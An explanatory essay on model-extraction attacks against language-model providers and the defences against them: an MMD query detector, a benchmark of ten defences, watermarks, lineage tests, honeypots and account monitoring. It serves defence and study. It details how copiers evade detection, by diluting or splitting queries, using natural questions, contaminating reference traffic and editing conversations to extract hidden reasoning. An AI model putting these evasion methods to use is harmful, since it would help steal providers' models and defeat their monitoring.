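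In June 2026, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, proposed a detector for text. It converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares a window of 1,500 new queries with past traffic that the provider believes to be honest. The comparison uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}(X,X) + \bar{k}(Y,Y) - 2\,\bar{k}(X,Y)$$

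$X$ is the past traffic, $Y$ is the new window, and each $\bar{k}$ is the average similarity between pairs of queries. Suppose two queries have a similarity of 1 if they are about the same subject and 0 otherwise, and honest customers ask about ten subjects equally often. Two honest queries then have an average similarity of 0.1. If a copier asks only about programming, one of the ten subjects, the average is 1 among the copier's queries and 0.1 between the copier's queries and honest ones. The result is 0.1 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.9. For two large honest batches, it would be close to zero.

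The statistic falls quickly when honest queries are mixed with the copier's. If the copier sends a share $\rho$ of the queries in the window, the statistic is multiplied by $\rho^2$. At a 5% share, the 0.9 in the example becomes 0.00225, which chance differences between small batches can easily hide.

To set the alarm, the detector compares honest batches with one another and uses a value that 95% of these comparisons stay below. It therefore needs no examples of copying. Liu and colleagues tested it on 14 pairings of copying queries with honest ones, alongside versions of PRADA and SEAT that they had adapted to text:

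| Detector | Honest windows flagged | Caught when 5% of queries are copying | Caught at 10% | Caught at 25% | Caught at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

When applied to text without the adaptations, the older methods flagged honest users about as often as copiers. PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of copiers, while SEAT flagged 14.3% of honest users and 15.0% of copiers.

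The new detector caught diluted traffic far more often when the windows were larger. In tests on five of the pairings, where 5% of queries were for copying, it caught 1.2% of windows of 100 queries and 74.4% of windows of 1,500.

The test was easier than real monitoring in some ways. Each pairing used one narrow kind of legitimate traffic, such as film reviews or medical questions. Sentences from Wikipedia stand out among film reviews, but they might not stand out among everything people ask a general assistant.

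A real campaign may also make up much less than 5% of a large provider's traffic. Alibaba's nearly 3 million exchanges a day would have reached 5% only if Claude handled at most about 60 million a day in total. A provider could raise the share by monitoring each account or group of linked accounts separately. This would also help identify which customers are copying, which an alarm on a window of mixed traffic doesn't do.

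Copying queries can also contaminate the reference traffic, which the detector treats as honest. When Liu and colleagues made copying queries 1% of the reference traffic, detection at the 5% level fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When copying queries made up 5% of it, the detector flagged 62.7% of the windows of honest traffic, because clean traffic now looked unusual. A provider that has overlooked a copying campaign for months could easily have contaminated reference traffic without knowing it.

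The researchers also tried choosing copying queries that looked more like honest ones. On a film-review task, this lowered detection at the 5% level from 84% to 70%, but the student's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%, because the copier had to avoid the most useful queries. They tested only two such strategies on this one task, so a cleverer copier might lose less accuracy.

### The October 2026 benchmark

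Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested ten defences, including the June detector, in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026). Shuze Liu and Yushun Dong, two of the detector's three creators, also worked on the benchmark, which makes its unfavourable results for their own method more credible.

The benchmark starts with six ways to copy a model using only its text answers. The teacher was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and the student one with 8 billion. Each method had 1,000 queries:

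| Method | Where the questions come from | How the student learns | Average accuracy | Similarity to the teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | A fixed list | Imitates the teacher's answers | 61.1% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | The list, put into templates | Imitates a shortened form of the answers | 61.1% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Generated from three starting questions | Imitates the teacher's answers | 59.1% | 0.349 |
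| LoRD | The fixed list | Compares its attempts with the teacher's | 57.4% | 0.289 |
| SODA | The fixed list | Learns to prefer the teacher's answers to its own | 61.1% | 0.338 |
| GAD | The fixed list | Learns to fool a model that tells the two apart | 55.8% | 0.148 |

Accuracy is the average over six standard tests, and a higher similarity score means closer imitation. Model Leeching produced one of the most accurate students, but that student had the lowest similarity score, so a provider looking for answers like its own could miss a capable copy. More elaborate training didn't reliably help.

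More queries didn't reliably help either. SeqKD's student scored 60.7% after 100 queries and 60.5% after 10,000. Meta had already trained the student extensively, so it isn't clear how much of its ability came from the teacher. That uncertainty also makes it hard to judge defences by how much they lower a student's accuracy.

For the detection test, Liu and colleagues divided the queries from SeqKD and QEDKS into 20 batches of 50 each. SeqKD's queries came mostly from a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots. QEDKS used templates and follow-up questions that a program generated.

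| Detector | Batches of natural questions caught | Batches of generated questions caught | Honest batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0 of 4 |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 1 of 4 |

So when a copier uses real people's questions, the text alone contains almost nothing these detectors can use. Copiers outside the laboratory already have such questions. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi re-sent its own users' requests to Claude.

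The researchers tested detection on only two of the six copying methods and on four honest batches, which are far too few to measure the false alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all honest batches would still have a 6% chance of flagging none of the four. All three detectors used only the text of the queries, whereas a provider can also use payment details, timing and account records. These may reveal a copier whose questions look natural, but neither the June study nor the benchmark measures how much they help.

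To test the defences, Liu and colleagues used a different pair of models, from Alibaba's Qwen family. Three defences alter the answers: antidistillation sampling, DOGe and trace rewriting. They tested each of these against SeqKD, QEDKS and SODA. The largest effect was a drop in the student's accuracy from 63.3% to 59.8%, when antidistillation sampling was used against QEDKS. In two of the nine combinations, the student did slightly better with the altered answers.

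### Watermarks and lineage tests

If monitoring misses a copier, the provider may still want to prove that a rival's model is a copy. One way is to check the rival's model for a watermark that the provider planted in its own model's answers. The benchmark includes three watermarks, called ADFP, GINSEW and Radioactivity.

Radioactivity's test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the model had never seen a watermarked answer. A very small value is evidence of copying. The benchmark applied the test to students trained on watermarked answers and to matching students trained on plain ones:

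| Copying method | Plain answers | Watermarked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |

With SeqKD, the test found no sign of the watermark. With QEDKS, it found overwhelming evidence of the watermark, even in the student that had never seen one. With SODA, the evidence was stronger for the student without the watermark than for the student with it. A company that relied on this test in court could accuse an innocent developer.

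ADFP usually gave no signal, and GINSEW's scores didn't consistently separate the two groups. A watermark might be easier to detect in a student trained on more than 1,000 answers. The benchmark also doesn't test the watermark that Ma and colleagues reported detecting with essentially no false alarms. It uses their trace rewriting only to weaken students.

A lineage test looks for signs that one model was derived from another, without needing a watermark. DuFFin, the lineage test in the benchmark, gives the teacher and a suspect model the same 508 multiple-choice questions and measures how often their answers match. The three copies matched the teacher on 25%, 25% and 47% of questions. Four models that had not been trained on the teacher's answers matched it on 28%, 36%, 55% and 71%.

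If you pair each copy with each of the other models, the copy scores higher in only 2 of 12 pairs, compared with about 6 expected by chance. The comparison is hard because three of the four other models also come from the Qwen family and may resemble the teacher for that reason. But a real investigator would face the same difficulty, since many developers build on the same published models.

A copier can try to remove a watermark by rewriting the answers before training. Liu and colleagues tested this with SeqKD, using a paraphrasing program and a translation into French and back. Paraphrasing lowered the student's accuracy by up to 3.6 percentage points, and translation lowered it by 5 to 11 points. Both also made the student's answers much less like the teacher's. Given these losses, a copier has little reason to rewrite the answers when the watermark is undetectable.

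### Honeypots

Dai and Dong's honeypot is designed to use up the copier's query budget. It targets copying programs that look for unfamiliar terms in each answer and ask about them next. When a session looks suspicious, the provider adds to its answers a sentence that mentions an obscure topic, such as an abandoned theory of medicine. If the copier asks about it, the provider gives a true answer that mentions three more topics of this kind. The researchers built a network of 1,500 such topics for medicine.

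In a medical test with 200 queries, over 90% of the copier's questions after detection were about honeypot topics. Across five medical, financial and legal tests with 500 queries, the student model's answers matched those of its teacher, GPT-4.1, on 37.8% of questions instead of 44.0%. None of 8,242 honest queries triggered the honeypot.

The honeypot's effect depends on how the copier works and on the alarm threshold. It had almost no effect on a copier with a fixed list of questions, which never follows the bait. When the copier divided its questions among 20 sessions, the honeypot reduced the student's agreement with the teacher on medical questions by 1.1 percentage points instead of 8.2. A slightly higher threshold delayed the honeypot's activation from the 5th query to the 115th, and the student then agreed with the teacher slightly more often than with no defence.

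### Monitors are guardrails too

Vassilev's theorem, which NIST presents as support for continuous monitoring, can't be a reason to trust monitoring more than filtering. Vassilev lists monitoring among the guardrails, so if the theorem showed that every finite set of guardrails must fail, it would apply to monitors as well.

A better reason is that a monitor has more information. A filter usually has to judge a single exchange immediately, while a monitor can compare thousands of queries, wait for more evidence and pass a doubtful case to a person. It can also succeed without recognising every copying query, as the example with four flags shows. Success is still not guaranteed, and all three detectors failed on the benchmark's natural questions. A theorem about finite rules therefore cannot settle how well monitoring works, which has to be tested by experiment.

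### Answers already taken

Dai and Dong object that query detection acts only after the copying has succeeded. The June study, which Dong also co-wrote, argues that monitoring can catch a copier before the copy is complete. The result of the four-flag example falls between these views.

Suppose the provider bans each account the moment it receives its fourth flag. By then, the average copying account will have collected about 385 of its 667 answers. So although the alarm catches 90% of copying accounts, the copiers keep 58% of the answers, or about 9 million of the 16 million.

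Linking accounts reduces the loss. If the imagined company watches groups of 20 accounts and acts at the tenth flag, it stops each group after about 1,000 questions, or 50 per account. Copiers with 24,000 accounts would still get about 1.2 million answers, 12 times as many as the company was willing to lose. To meet its target, the company would have to recognise much larger groups or prevent most of the accounts from being opened.

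Real campaigns have also lasted long enough to collect a lot of data. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that extracted hidden reasoning by manipulating conversations with OpenAI's models. The earliest activity OpenAI observed was in the first week of July. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax's campaign, even though it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Neither provider can take the answers back. A ban can still keep a copier from using the next, better model, unless the copier returns under another name.

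### What the provider has to record

A provider has to keep records of each customer's activity to add up flags. A copier who spreads 667 questions over a month asks about 22 a day and takes about 18 days to collect four flags, so the records have to go back at least that far. Linking accounts also requires payment details, network addresses and request times.

These records can identify people. Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. The same method could identify a journalist, or a patient asking about an illness. Anyone who broke into the provider's systems could also misuse the records.

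Dai and Dong acknowledge that someone could repurpose their detector to monitor users. The detector uses statistics from one session instead of the user's identity, which protects privacy but also explains why attackers can evade it so well by splitting their questions among 20 sessions. They suggest adding up suspicion across sessions or accounts, but that would require some of the tracking their design avoids.

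A provider could better protect customers' privacy by keeping only the number of flags for each account and deleting the text after a few days. But an investigator then couldn't check whether an old flag was justified, and a customer who lost an account by mistake would have less evidence for an appeal.

### What monitoring tells engineers to patch

Monitoring and patching often address the same weakness at different times. Anthropic noticed copiers editing conversations to make Claude repeat its encrypted reasoning, then changed its API to reject the edited conversations. The patch also stops copiers Anthropic hasn't noticed, on every account and model it covers, whereas a ban would have affected only the accounts Anthropic had found.

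A patch can also make monitoring easier. Before OpenAI closed the logit-bias leak in 2024, finding the hidden size of its smallest model took roughly 260,000 queries, judging by the method's rate of a quarter of a query per logit. The slower method that still worked afterwards needed about 15 times as many queries, which gave a monitor more chances to notice the attack.

Jailbreaks also call for both monitoring and patching. Monitoring can reveal a bypass sooner, but that helps only if the provider can then apply a patch or a ban.

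When someone copies a model by asking it ordinary questions, there is no flaw to patch, so monitoring does take the place of patching, along with limits on who can buy access and how much of its reasoning the model reveals. Detection from text was weakest for this kind of copying in the October benchmark, so a provider has to rely on what it knows about the accounts.
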